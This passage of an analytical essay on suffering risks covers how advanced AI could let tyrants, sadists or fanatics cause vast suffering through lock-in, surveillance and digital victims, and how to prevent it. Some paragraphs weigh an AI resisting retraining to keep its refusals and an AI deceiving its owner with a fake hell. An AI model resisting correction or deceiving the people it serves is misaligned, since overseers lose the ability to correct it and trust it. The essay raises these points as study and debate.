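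MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the same surveillance could expose a group plotting a coup. Surveillance would therefore help whoever already held power. In a democracy it might stop a tyrant from taking over, but if he succeeded anyway, he would control the surveillance and could use it against everyone who wanted to remove him.

Digital victims would make secrecy even easier, because they could not escape or smuggle out a letter, and their captor would need no guards who might talk. If digital minds could suffer and ordinary computers could run them, a private person could do at home what Fritzl did in his cellar, to more victims and with less risk that a neighbour would notice. A government could probably prevent this only by monitoring what people run on their own computers, which would give it another powerful means of surveillance.

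Death has so far limited how long any ruler could hold power. MacAskill calls it a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s or training an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and the AI copies would not have needed to feel anything to rule as he did.

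Copies of Stalin would be an odd choice for a loyal army, though, because thousands of them might not cooperate for long. Althaus and Baumann describe how he repeatedly turned against former friends and comrades, and each copy would presumably share his ambition and his suspicion of rivals. A tyrant would be safer with AI systems that did not seek power.

The tyrant would not have to live for ever either. MacAskill summarises a proposal by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in which a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AI to enforce it, with control of the police and the military. The founders store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still follow the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

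If such a constitution required the punishment of some group, no successor could end the punishment. A ruler's death, the clearest limit in the historical record, would then no longer help his victims. The rulers might also design later generations to approve of the regime, and would then have little need to watch them.

MacAskill expects that people will be able to alter their own minds permanently. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith. Similarly, someone who had condemned his enemies to endless punishment could make sure he never felt pity for them, leaving no hope that he would one day reconsider.

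The values that lock-in made permanent could be kind or cruel. Even a cruel ruler who lived for ever could lose interest in hurting people, especially if he felt as bad afterwards as the sadists in Chester's experiments did. A ruler who believed that his enemies deserved eternal pain would have a stronger reason to continue.

Of all this, only surveillance and the exact copying of AI systems exist today. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays argue that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists such lock-in among the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The obvious objection is that no society has ever stopped changing.

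MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, though not that history resembles a roulette wheel. His better argument is that technology could remove the particular obstacles that kept earlier rulers from controlling the future, such as their own deaths and their inability to choose their successors' values.

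But an exact copy of a loyal AI might not stay loyal in new circumstances. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section stopped most of Mythos 5's simulated attacks without any change to its weights. A regime could test its enforcer thoroughly and still have little idea how it would behave in a situation that first arose 300 years later. The regime could update the AI for such situations, but each update might also alter the goals it was meant to preserve.

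A tyrant with fast digital victims could do immense harm without lock-in. The Khmer Rouge held power for three years and nine months. In that time, a million digital minds running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a total of 3.75 billion years. Lock-in matters much more if the victims live at ordinary human speed.

### Rescue from outside

The Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes ended when foreign armies invaded. A future tyrant could prevent such an invasion by controlling the whole world, but that might not be necessary. MacAskill describes lasting "defense-dominance", in which defending a territory is so much easier than attacking it that no power can conquer another. A cruel regime could then survive indefinitely with a small share of the world's resources.

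North Korea already shows how this could work. Its economy is tiny compared with those of its enemies, but it has nuclear weapons, and no foreign power has invaded to close its prison camps. AI could strengthen such deterrence. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a country might use advanced AI to irrevocably commit itself to retaliating if attacked, even if retaliating would hurt it too. Rescuers would then know that the country would carry out its threat. Settlements in space might be even harder to reach and easier to defend.

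A small share could still mean a vast number of victims. In a civilisation of a trillion minds, a regime that controlled one per cent of them would rule ten billion.

Outsiders might also not care enough to intervene, as suggested by the wars against Hitler and Pol Pot, which were not fought mainly to stop the killing. If the victims were digital, a government that wanted to avoid a war could say that nobody knew whether the victims felt anything.

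However, an advantage for defenders would also protect other countries from the cruel regime and keep it small. If attackers had the advantage, an alliance could free the victims, but a tyrant with the strongest army could conquer everyone. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would favor attackers or defenders.

Other countries would have options short of war, too. A small regime would need advanced chips to run large numbers of digital minds, and in December 2026 it would depend on a handful of foreign companies to make them. Other countries could also offer the regime money or territory to stop. Such an offer might work on a ruler who used suffering as a threat, but probably not on a fanatic who saw any compromise with evil as a betrayal.

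### If digital minds cannot feel

There is no accepted test for whether a computer system has experiences. The case that one could is strongest for detailed brain emulations, which don't yet exist. If experience depends on how a brain's parts affect one another, an emulation that reproduced those effects should have it too, but if it depends on living tissue, no emulation will ever feel anything. Present-day language models have a much less brain-like structure, so they are less likely to suffer than detailed emulations would be.

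Bradley and Saad think that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. That is a reasonable rule for how to treat it, but it does not show that anyone is suffering. If digital minds feel nothing, the billion subjective years contain no suffering. A sadist who believed they could suffer would be tormenting nobody and, if Chester's migraine experiment is a guide, might be satisfied with digital minds and leave people alone.

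The other routes don't depend on this question.

| Proposed change | Does it require digital minds that can feel? | Closest thing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lives for human victims | No | Ordinary medicine |
| Victims that someone can copy, restore or speed up | Yes | Imperfect simulation of a roundworm |
| AI guards and soldiers | No | Obedient models that still need human staff around them |
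| AI surveillance | No | Automated searches of messages and images |
| A ruler or constitution that never dies | No | Exact copies of AI models |
| Protection from foreign rescue | No | Nuclear deterrence |

The harm to humans alone could still be enormous. If a world government kept one per cent of eight billion people in torment for 1,000 years, replacing those who died, the total would be 80 billion years of torment. No tyrant has inflicted suffering on that scale. But a million digital minds running 1,000 times as fast as human minds would reach the same total in 80 years, and their owner could add more minds much faster than a government could raise more people.

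Animals could be victims in even larger numbers, and a torturer could breed new ones instead of extending the lives of existing ones. But retribution is rarely a motive for hurting them, because few people believe that a chicken deserves to suffer. Sadists do hurt animals, but farming hurts far more of them as a by-product of producing food.

Even if digital minds cannot feel, AI could make deliberate cruelty worse than anything in history. But this cruelty would probably not amount to an s-risk in Baumann's sense if the victims were confined to one planet, because reaching that scale would take settlements on many worlds or an extremely long time.

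### Whose intentions the AI would follow

Intent alignment protects people from a system that misunderstands its instructions or pursues goals of its own, but not from the person who controls it. The more reliably the AI carries out that person's wishes, the more completely it replaces the staff who might have refused or made mistakes.

An unreliable AI could still be dangerous. It might ignore the ruler's wish to hurt people, but it might also pursue a distorted version of that wish. It could then get many details wrong and still cause misery, whereas making people flourish requires getting many things right.

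One alternative is to build AI that serves what its controller would want after careful reflection, rather than what he wants now. That might restrain an angry ruler who would later regret his orders. It would do less to restrain a fanatic who regards doubt as a sin, because the person he would like to become may be even more certain than he is. Another is to give the AI fixed moral principles that apply to whoever uses it, but a tyrant with his own developers would choose those principles himself.

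Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accordingly treats several problems as separate tasks: giving AI good values, controlling it, making it "corrigible" (willing to let people correct it), preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, and deciding what rights AIs should have. Progress on one can leave the others unsolved or make them harder. For example, Bradley and Saad argue that standard safety techniques such as confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals could seriously wrong an AI that had moral interests.

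Refusals raise a similar conflict. If an AI refused to help with torture but allowed people to retrain it, a ruler could remove the refusal. An AI that resisted retraining would prevent this, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting its values if they turned out to be badly wrong. A possible compromise is an AI that refuses to take part but does not resist correction, combined with a rule that several independent groups must agree before anyone retrains it.

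Refusals would probably matter most before a tyrant had full control. Until then, he would depend at least partly on models that other people had trained, and a model that refused to help with a coup could stop him from ever being able to train his own. An executive with unrestricted access to a new model would be harder to stop this way, because he might get a version that his company had not yet trained to refuse requests.

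## How intent changes an estimate of the risk

The danger from an AI that carries out any order depends on the orders people give it. David Althaus and his co-authors, who ran the survey on eternal punishment, argue that malice will matter more as technology advances, based partly on a count of history's worst mass killings. On numbers alone, one might expect indifference to do far more damage than malice, since few people seem to want mass suffering but a great many tolerate it as a by-product of something else.

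### Counting the dead

Althaus and his co-authors count 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of these deaths, or 68%. They think fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten, all except the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo.

They then compared motives in the episodes that killed more than 500,000 people each, which together killed 253 million. They attributed 174 million of these deaths, or 69%, to fanatical actors and 40 million to non-fanatical actors, which leaves 39 million in neither group. Democracies were responsible for less than 3% of the deaths.

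One reader suspected circular reasoning, because the authors had counted only deliberate killing. The authors replied that people also kill deliberately for land, money or strategic advantage, so they could have found that most of the killers were not fanatics. This answers the objection, but the selection still affects the result, because it is often unclear whether a famine was deliberate. The authors included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because evidence suggests Stalin deliberately made it worse. They left out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million.

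They say that including famines would change little, because fanaticism also drove the Great Leap Forward. Adding 30 million deaths from Mao's famine and 30 million from famines in India brings the total to 313 million, of which fanatics would have caused 204 million, or 65%. If Mao's famine counts as a blunder instead, the fanatics' share falls to 56%.

The starting date also matters. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800. Another reader thought that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism were the worst atrocities of all. In this reader's view, they happened because one side was far stronger, and they would have harmed just as many people without any ideology. The reader made an exception for Stalin's Great Purge, which was useless even to the state that carried it out.

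The largest omission is farmed animals. Althaus and his co-authors call factory farming arguably the greatest moral catastrophe of our time and put its toll at hundreds of billions of animals a year, but they left it out for methodological and practical reasons. If an animal's death counted one ten-thousandth as much as a human's, 200 billion deaths a year would match their entire list in about 13 years. The conclusion that fanatics cause most of the harm therefore applies only to deliberate harm to humans.

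Deaths are also a poor measure of suffering. The paper uses them because they are easier to count, and it points out that North Korea's government has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades while making life miserable for most of its 26 million people. Better data would not fully solve the problem, because people can want to kill without wanting their victims to suffer. The SS court that tried Max Täubner, for example, wanted the Jews dead and still objected to his cruelty. A count of fanatical killings shows how dangerous people filled with certainty and hatred become when they have an army, but not how often they wanted their victims to suffer.

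### Whether technology will leave only intended harm

Althaus and his co-authors left out accidents because they think that what people want will matter more and more. Most people who have died since 1800 died of disease, hunger or old age, and we can't learn what anyone wanted from those deaths, as we can from deliberate killing. Infectious disease and starvation already kill a much smaller share of people than they did in 1800, and a civilisation with nearly complete control over nature could abolish both. Any suffering that remained would exist because somebody with power wanted it, or at least accepted it.

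The argument is weakest for suffering that people merely accept. Factory farmers don't want hens to be in pain and have always known how to give them more space, but space costs money. Better control over nature made the animals' suffering worse, because antibiotics and improved feed made it practical to crowd thousands of them together indoors. Althaus and his co-authors write that colonial rule and a doctrine of leaving markets alone worsened famines in British India that had begun as droughts. In both cases, people with the power to reduce the suffering had other priorities.

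The authors reply that by-products are easier to remove than goals. Someone who loves wild nature values the forest and the animals, not the animals' pain, and might agree to a change that removed only the pain. If he were reluctant, others could offer him something in return. For wild animals to become an s-risk, settlers would have to spread them to other planets and then refuse every attempt to help the animals. The authors think such stubbornness would be close to fanaticism.

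This works better for a nature lover whom somebody has approached than for a company with a trillion digital workers and no idea whether they can suffer. Nobody would pay to end suffering they didn't believe existed. Even if the company suspected the truth, it might lose its customers by switching to a kinder design that ran 1% slower, unless the law made its competitors use the same design. Technology can make natural suffering a matter of choice, as the authors say, but it can also create new industries that cause suffering as a by-product, such as factory farming, which is younger than most of the technologies that made human life safer.

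### A model with three factors

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to follow. The expected suffering from a given motive is the product of three numbers:

expected suffering = probability of control × share of resources × intensity

The first is the chance that people with this motive come to control the future. The second is the share of all resources they would then use in ways that cause suffering. Intensity is the amount of suffering per unit of resources, on a scale where ordinary by-product suffering counts as 1. It depends on how badly each victim suffers and how many victims the same resources can support.

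All the numbers below are invented.

| Case | Probability of control | Share of resources | Intensity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering as a by-product | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Intended suffering | 0.001 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.002 |
| Intended, by people three times as likely to gain control | 0.003 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.006 |
| Intended, by people who are soon satisfied | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 200 | 0.000002 |

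In the first two rows, intended suffering is 200 times less likely than by-product suffering but 200 times as intense, so the two matter equally. Intensity could plausibly differ by a large factor, because a farmer spends money on producing meat and the pain is a by-product, while someone who wanted pain would spend everything on causing it and choose the victims and conditions for that purpose.

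No instrument measures suffering on such a scale, so a figure like 200 is partly a moral judgement. It could be read as the number of days of lesser misery a person would accept to avoid one day of torture. People would give very different figures, and some would say that no amount of lesser misery could be as bad. For them, intended suffering may account for most of the estimate even if it is extremely unlikely.

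Multiplying averages, as the simple model does, also underestimates the risk if the people who want the worst suffering also want the most of it, which seems likely. Suppose that half of all malevolent rulers would use 1.9% of resources at an intensity of 390, and the other half 0.1% at an intensity of 10. The averages are 1% and 200, as in the table, and their product is 2. But the true average is (0.019 × 390 + 0.001 × 10) / 2, or about 3.7.

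### Whether malevolent people gain power more often

Althaus and Baumann name seven dictators besides Hitler, Mao and Stalin who clearly had strongly elevated dark traits, including Saddam Hussein, Mussolini and Pol Pot. A list of malevolent rulers can't show how often malevolent people gain power, because it leaves out those who never did. Althaus and Baumann also name leaders who rose in fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius.

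It is better to measure people's personalities before they have power. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did so in *People with disagreeable personalities*. In two studies, of 457 and 214 people, they compared participants' personalities as students with their power at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable participants had gained no more power than the others. The standardised effect of disagreeableness was about 0.05 in the larger study and 0.02 in the smaller, neither distinguishable from zero, while the effect of extraversion was about 0.25 in both.

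Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues, which tended to raise their power, but they were also less generous, which tended to lower it by about as much. Even in organisations with a combative culture, being disagreeable made no detectable difference to a person's power.

The result is reassuring about offices, but it concerns disagreeable people, who may only be cold and quarrelsome. Very few of the participants can have been malevolent in Althaus and Baumann's sense. Anderson cautioned that the findings don't directly cover electoral politics, although he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies too (Medical Xpress, 2020). Some political leaders can also have their rivals arrested, which an office manager can't do.

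Research on the dark traits themselves suggests that people who have them are slightly more likely to become leaders. A meta-analysis of 92 samples by Landay, Harms and Credé, whose abstract is reproduced by Medical Brief, found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they conclude that organisations completely fail to screen out men with such tendencies but penalise women who behave in stereotypically male ways. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but no better at leading. Extraversion explained why they were more likely to become leaders, which fits the result from Anderson's team.

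Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) estimated that about 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, and that the share is 12.9% in samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives. These figures depend heavily on the test. With the usual clinical checklist, which gives more weight to criminal behaviour, the estimate for all adults is 1.2%. Maier and colleagues (2022) found that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of the Dark Factor, though students are a poor comparison for people in mid-career.

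Together, these studies suggest that dark traits make a person at most a few times as likely as other people to gain ordinary kinds of power. A threefold advantage would triple the estimate of intended suffering, as in the third row of the table, but it could not raise a chance of one in a thousand to one in five. Even if malevolent people had no advantage, some would still reach the top by luck, at about the same rate as everyone else.

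Revolutions may select leaders differently from offices and companies. Althaus and Baumann think it plausible that political instability helps malevolent people to rise, and Lenin, Mao and the leaders of Iran's revolution all came to power by force. Someone who used AI to take over a state would have gone through a similar selection. They would not have needed the goodwill of colleagues, which disagreeable people lacked in Anderson's studies, so we can learn little about such a person from studies of offices and companies.

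Fanatics also handicap themselves by rejecting evidence, quarrelling with possible allies and driving away talented people, as the Nazis did when Jewish physicists fled to countries that were soon at war with Germany. Althaus and his co-authors classed only the governments of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly fanatical. Together these ruled about 2% of the world's people and produced about 0.5% of its output. But the handicaps take time to have an effect, and would matter less if a fanatic got control of advanced AI early.

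### How much suffering would be enough

In the model, the probability of control differs between motives by a factor of a few hundred. The share of resources could differ by a factor of billions, which makes it the most uncertain of the three numbers.

Selfish desires usually have limits. Most people who owned a galaxy would have no use for a second, and a sadist who enjoys watching others suffer can only watch so much. The 30 sadistic offenders in the FBI study soon wanted another victim, but they didn't want a billion at once. A sadist who lived for 1,000 years and always kept 1,000 people in torment would cause a million years of agony, which is horrifying but tiny by the standards of s-risks. If most sadists are like this, the last row of the table describes them better than the second, and the expected harm from sadism is almost nothing compared with by-product suffering.

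Moral convictions tend to have no such limit. Someone who believes that punishing each sinner makes the world better has a reason to punish all of them, whether or not he can watch. This is partly why Althaus and his co-authors consider fanatics more dangerous than ordinary malevolent people. They expect the malevolent to be more selfish and opportunistic, while a fanatic may want to rearrange the whole universe to fit his beliefs.

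But retribution is limited by the number of guilty people, which the paper doesn't discuss. A retributivist wants particular wrongdoers to suffer, so creating new people in order to punish them would make no sense to him. There is no similar limit on how long the punishment could last. If a regime condemned a billion people and kept them in torment for a million years, the total would be 10^15 person-years, as much as the world's present population would live through in 125,000 years.

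The number of people a regime considers guilty can also grow. In a purity spiral, members of a movement compete to prove their devotion by demanding harsher punishments and finding new traitors. The French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution both developed this way. A regime that had punished all its original enemies might then start on its own supporters. Purity spirals have usually ended when frightened supporters turned on the leaders or the leader called a halt. A ruler whose army and police were AI systems would have less to fear from his supporters, but also less need to keep finding traitors among them.

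### Substitutes and payments

Simulations that feel nothing could reduce the harm without changing what the torturer wants. Chester's migraine experiment suggests that some sadists might be content as long as they believed their victims suffered.

A torturer who only wanted pleasure might accept the simulation even if he knew it felt nothing. One who wanted the suffering itself would refuse. A retributivist would have a second reason to refuse, because a simulation that looks like his enemy has done nothing wrong.

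An AI could still fool either of them. Althaus and his co-authors worry about an AI so eager to please a religious fanatic that it builds a real hell to match his scriptures without being asked. An AI willing to deceive him could instead show him a hell with nobody in it, which would take fewer resources. The danger comes from an AI that is sycophantic enough to create what its user expects but cares too little about suffering to fake it. But relying on such deception would be a poor plan, because it is hard to tell an AI that deceives its owner for good reasons from one that does so for bad reasons.

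Others could also offer the torturer something in exchange for stopping. Such a trade works if they care more about ending the suffering than he does about continuing it. People who cause suffering as a by-product should usually accept, because they only need compensation for whatever they give up by avoiding it. A conqueror who wants territory might accept as well. Althaus and his co-authors ask why a ruler like Genghis Khan would insist on anyone's eternal torment if he could have more land instead. They expect that selfish sadists would also stop if offered enough.

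Fanatics may not accept payment, because offering them money for something they hold sacred can make them angrier. In 1995 Yigal Amir murdered Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, because Rabin was prepared to give up land that Amir believed God had promised to the Jews. Paying Amir would not have addressed that grievance.

Paying people not to torture would also make cruelty a source of income, and people without cruel wishes might pretend to have them. William MacAskill has warned that agents able to change their own values might choose to want suffering in order to strengthen their bargaining position. A payment system would therefore need a way to tell old wishes from new ones, or a rule against paying anyone to stop doing something that was already illegal.

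### Threats without sadism

Someone can plan extreme suffering without wanting any of it. For example, a power in a territorial dispute might know that its rival cares about digital minds and threaten to torture a million of them unless the rival gives way. Nobody suffers if the threat works, but if the rival refuses, the first power may carry out the threat so that its next one will be believed.

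The suffering caused by a threat is intended, but as a means to an end. It may still be as intense as anything a sadist would choose, because a threat is most effective when it involves what the other side most wants to avoid. Threats are therefore hard to classify for anyone who divides future suffering into malice and indifference, since a completely callous negotiator could cause the same suffering as a sadist without feeling any malice.

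Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a great power makes such a threat, a one in ten chance that the other side refuses, and a one in ten chance that the first power then carries out the threat. The combined probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as the invented probability that a malevolent person gains control. If the shares and intensities were also the same, threats would matter as much as sadism.

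Malevolence and fanaticism probably increase this risk. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people are less reluctant than others to make threats. They cite a study of criminal offenders, 45% of whom had been convicted of robbery or extortion. Antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among them as in a comparison group, but this is better evidence about criminals than about political leaders. They also cite a finding that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism correlate with threats of punishment in the workplace. This is more relevant, though the workplace is very different from war.

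Other people believe fanatics' threats, because fanatics seem ready to suffer for their cause, but doubt that they would keep an agreement with people they consider evil. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Less than two years later, Hitler broke his pact with Stalin. When nobody trusts the promises that could settle a dispute, threats are more likely to fail, and the people who made them are more likely to carry them out.

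### Prevention for different motives

Sadists, fanatics and indifferent people respond to different things, so a measure that stops one may have no effect on the others. Screening leaders for dark traits would barely affect factory farming. A kind chief executive of a poultry company would face the same prices as a callous one, and if she doubled the space for each bird, a cheaper competitor could take her customers. Cheap meat grown from cells would do far more to reduce factory farming, and so would a law that applied to every producer. For digital workers, the equivalents might be designing them so that they can't suffer, and rules that stop companies from gaining an advantage by using workers that might.

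Screening makes more sense against sadists. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful technologies. The organisation knows of very little work on the subject. The main obstacle is that most existing tests are questionnaires or interviews, in which an intelligent malevolent person can lie.

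Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that people can't manipulate. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, although he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might reveal whether he feels pleasure or distress when he sees someone in pain, but this would take much more research. Althaus and Baumann compare such tests to a top-secret security clearance, for which officials interview former spouses and neighbours and read psychiatric records. People accept such intrusive checks when the stakes are high enough, though they wouldn't for an ordinary job.

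Even a good test would often flag harmless people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag nine dangerous candidates and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of those flagged would be dangerous. A positive result might justify looking more closely at someone, but not a public verdict. Althaus and Baumann recognise that a government could also abuse such a test by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

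They also consider screening the people whose brains would serve as models for the first emulations, since a single malevolent person could be copied millions of times. Very cautiously, they also suggest selecting embryos with a lower genetic risk of dark traits. A state could use the same methods to breed obedient citizens. Children selected this way would also take decades to reach positions of power, probably too late to affect who controls the first very powerful AI.

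Some political reforms would not require testing individuals. Althaus and Baumann favour measures that reduce polarisation and reward cooperation between parties, because ruthless people do well in bitter contests. They also suggest increasing the share of women among leaders, since very high levels of dark traits are more common in men. They mention choosing officials by lot, which would make malevolence as common in office as in the population. That would be an improvement if elections favour ruthless people, but not if voters are good at rejecting them.

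None of this would reliably stop a fanatic, who may be honest, brave and kind to his friends. Althaus and his co-authors hope to make fanaticism less attractive, partly by reducing polarisation. They point to Germany, where the Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933. Among other reforms, they discuss proportional representation for the United States, which would encourage more parties and give each party a reason not to treat all the others as enemies. But Germany already used proportional representation in those years, so it is at best a weak protection in a severe crisis.

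Preventing coups would help against sadists, fanatics and merely ambitious people who might use threats, and it doesn't require working out what a plotter wants. The reader who blamed atrocities on differences in power would go further and spread power as widely as possible, because even a good ruler's values may change. Althaus and his co-authors object that wars are more likely between equals than when one side is overwhelmingly strong, and that the values of whoever has the power matter most.

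Dividing power among many rulers makes total catastrophe much less likely, but it doesn't reduce the expected amount of suffering unless the other rulers can and will interfere. Suppose that one ruler in a thousand would use everything he controls to make others suffer. If a single ruler controls the whole world, there is a 0.1% chance that all its resources go to torture. If 1,000 rulers each control a thousandth, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them would do this, and the expected share of resources that go to torture is still 0.1%. A federation whose common laws let its members interfere would therefore be safer than a thousand fully sovereign states.

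Althaus and his co-authors suggest that the most important of these laws would be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. It would apply to a sadist, a retributivist and someone carrying out a threat, so a court would not have to decide the accused's motive. But it would not apply to a company whose digital workers suffered as a by-product, because that suffering would not be deliberate. A law against causing extreme suffering through negligence could cover such a company, but it would be harder to agree on because many more people would have to change how they lived.

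If a state never gave in to a certain kind of threat, and its opponents knew this, they would gain nothing by making one. But a state that refused and had underestimated its opponent's resolve could bring about the suffering it feared. Developers can also try to train AI systems not to carry out such threats, which would make the threats less credible. That would protect victims only from owners who couldn't retrain the system.

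### The risk of spreading the idea

Publicity about these dangers might itself do harm. Jim Buhler, a writer on s-risks, raised this worry in a research agenda he drafted in 2024. He thinks it very unlikely by default that anyone would ever deliberately create suffering on an astronomical scale, but research and warnings could give the idea to people who would not otherwise have had it. It is not obvious that this work would prevent more harm than it caused. He suggests looking for historical evidence on whether cruel traits became more or less common after they became widely known.

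The 764 network gives some support to his concern, because its members adopted aims and methods from earlier groups. But those groups offered teenagers an audience and a route to status, which a discussion of prevention does not. The idea of endless punishment is thousands of years old, and billions of people already know it from their religion. A malevolent reader might still learn from the newer literature that technology could make such punishment real.

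Buhler also worries that measures against sadism might increase s-risks in some other way. He gives the example of spite, which can protect people from exploitation. People who will punish a bully even when they suffer for it are less attractive victims, so removing every hostile tendency from AI systems might leave them open to threats from other systems that kept theirs. He would rather reduce the wish for others to suffer and leave a willingness to retaliate, but researchers would first have to show that they can tell the two apart in practice.
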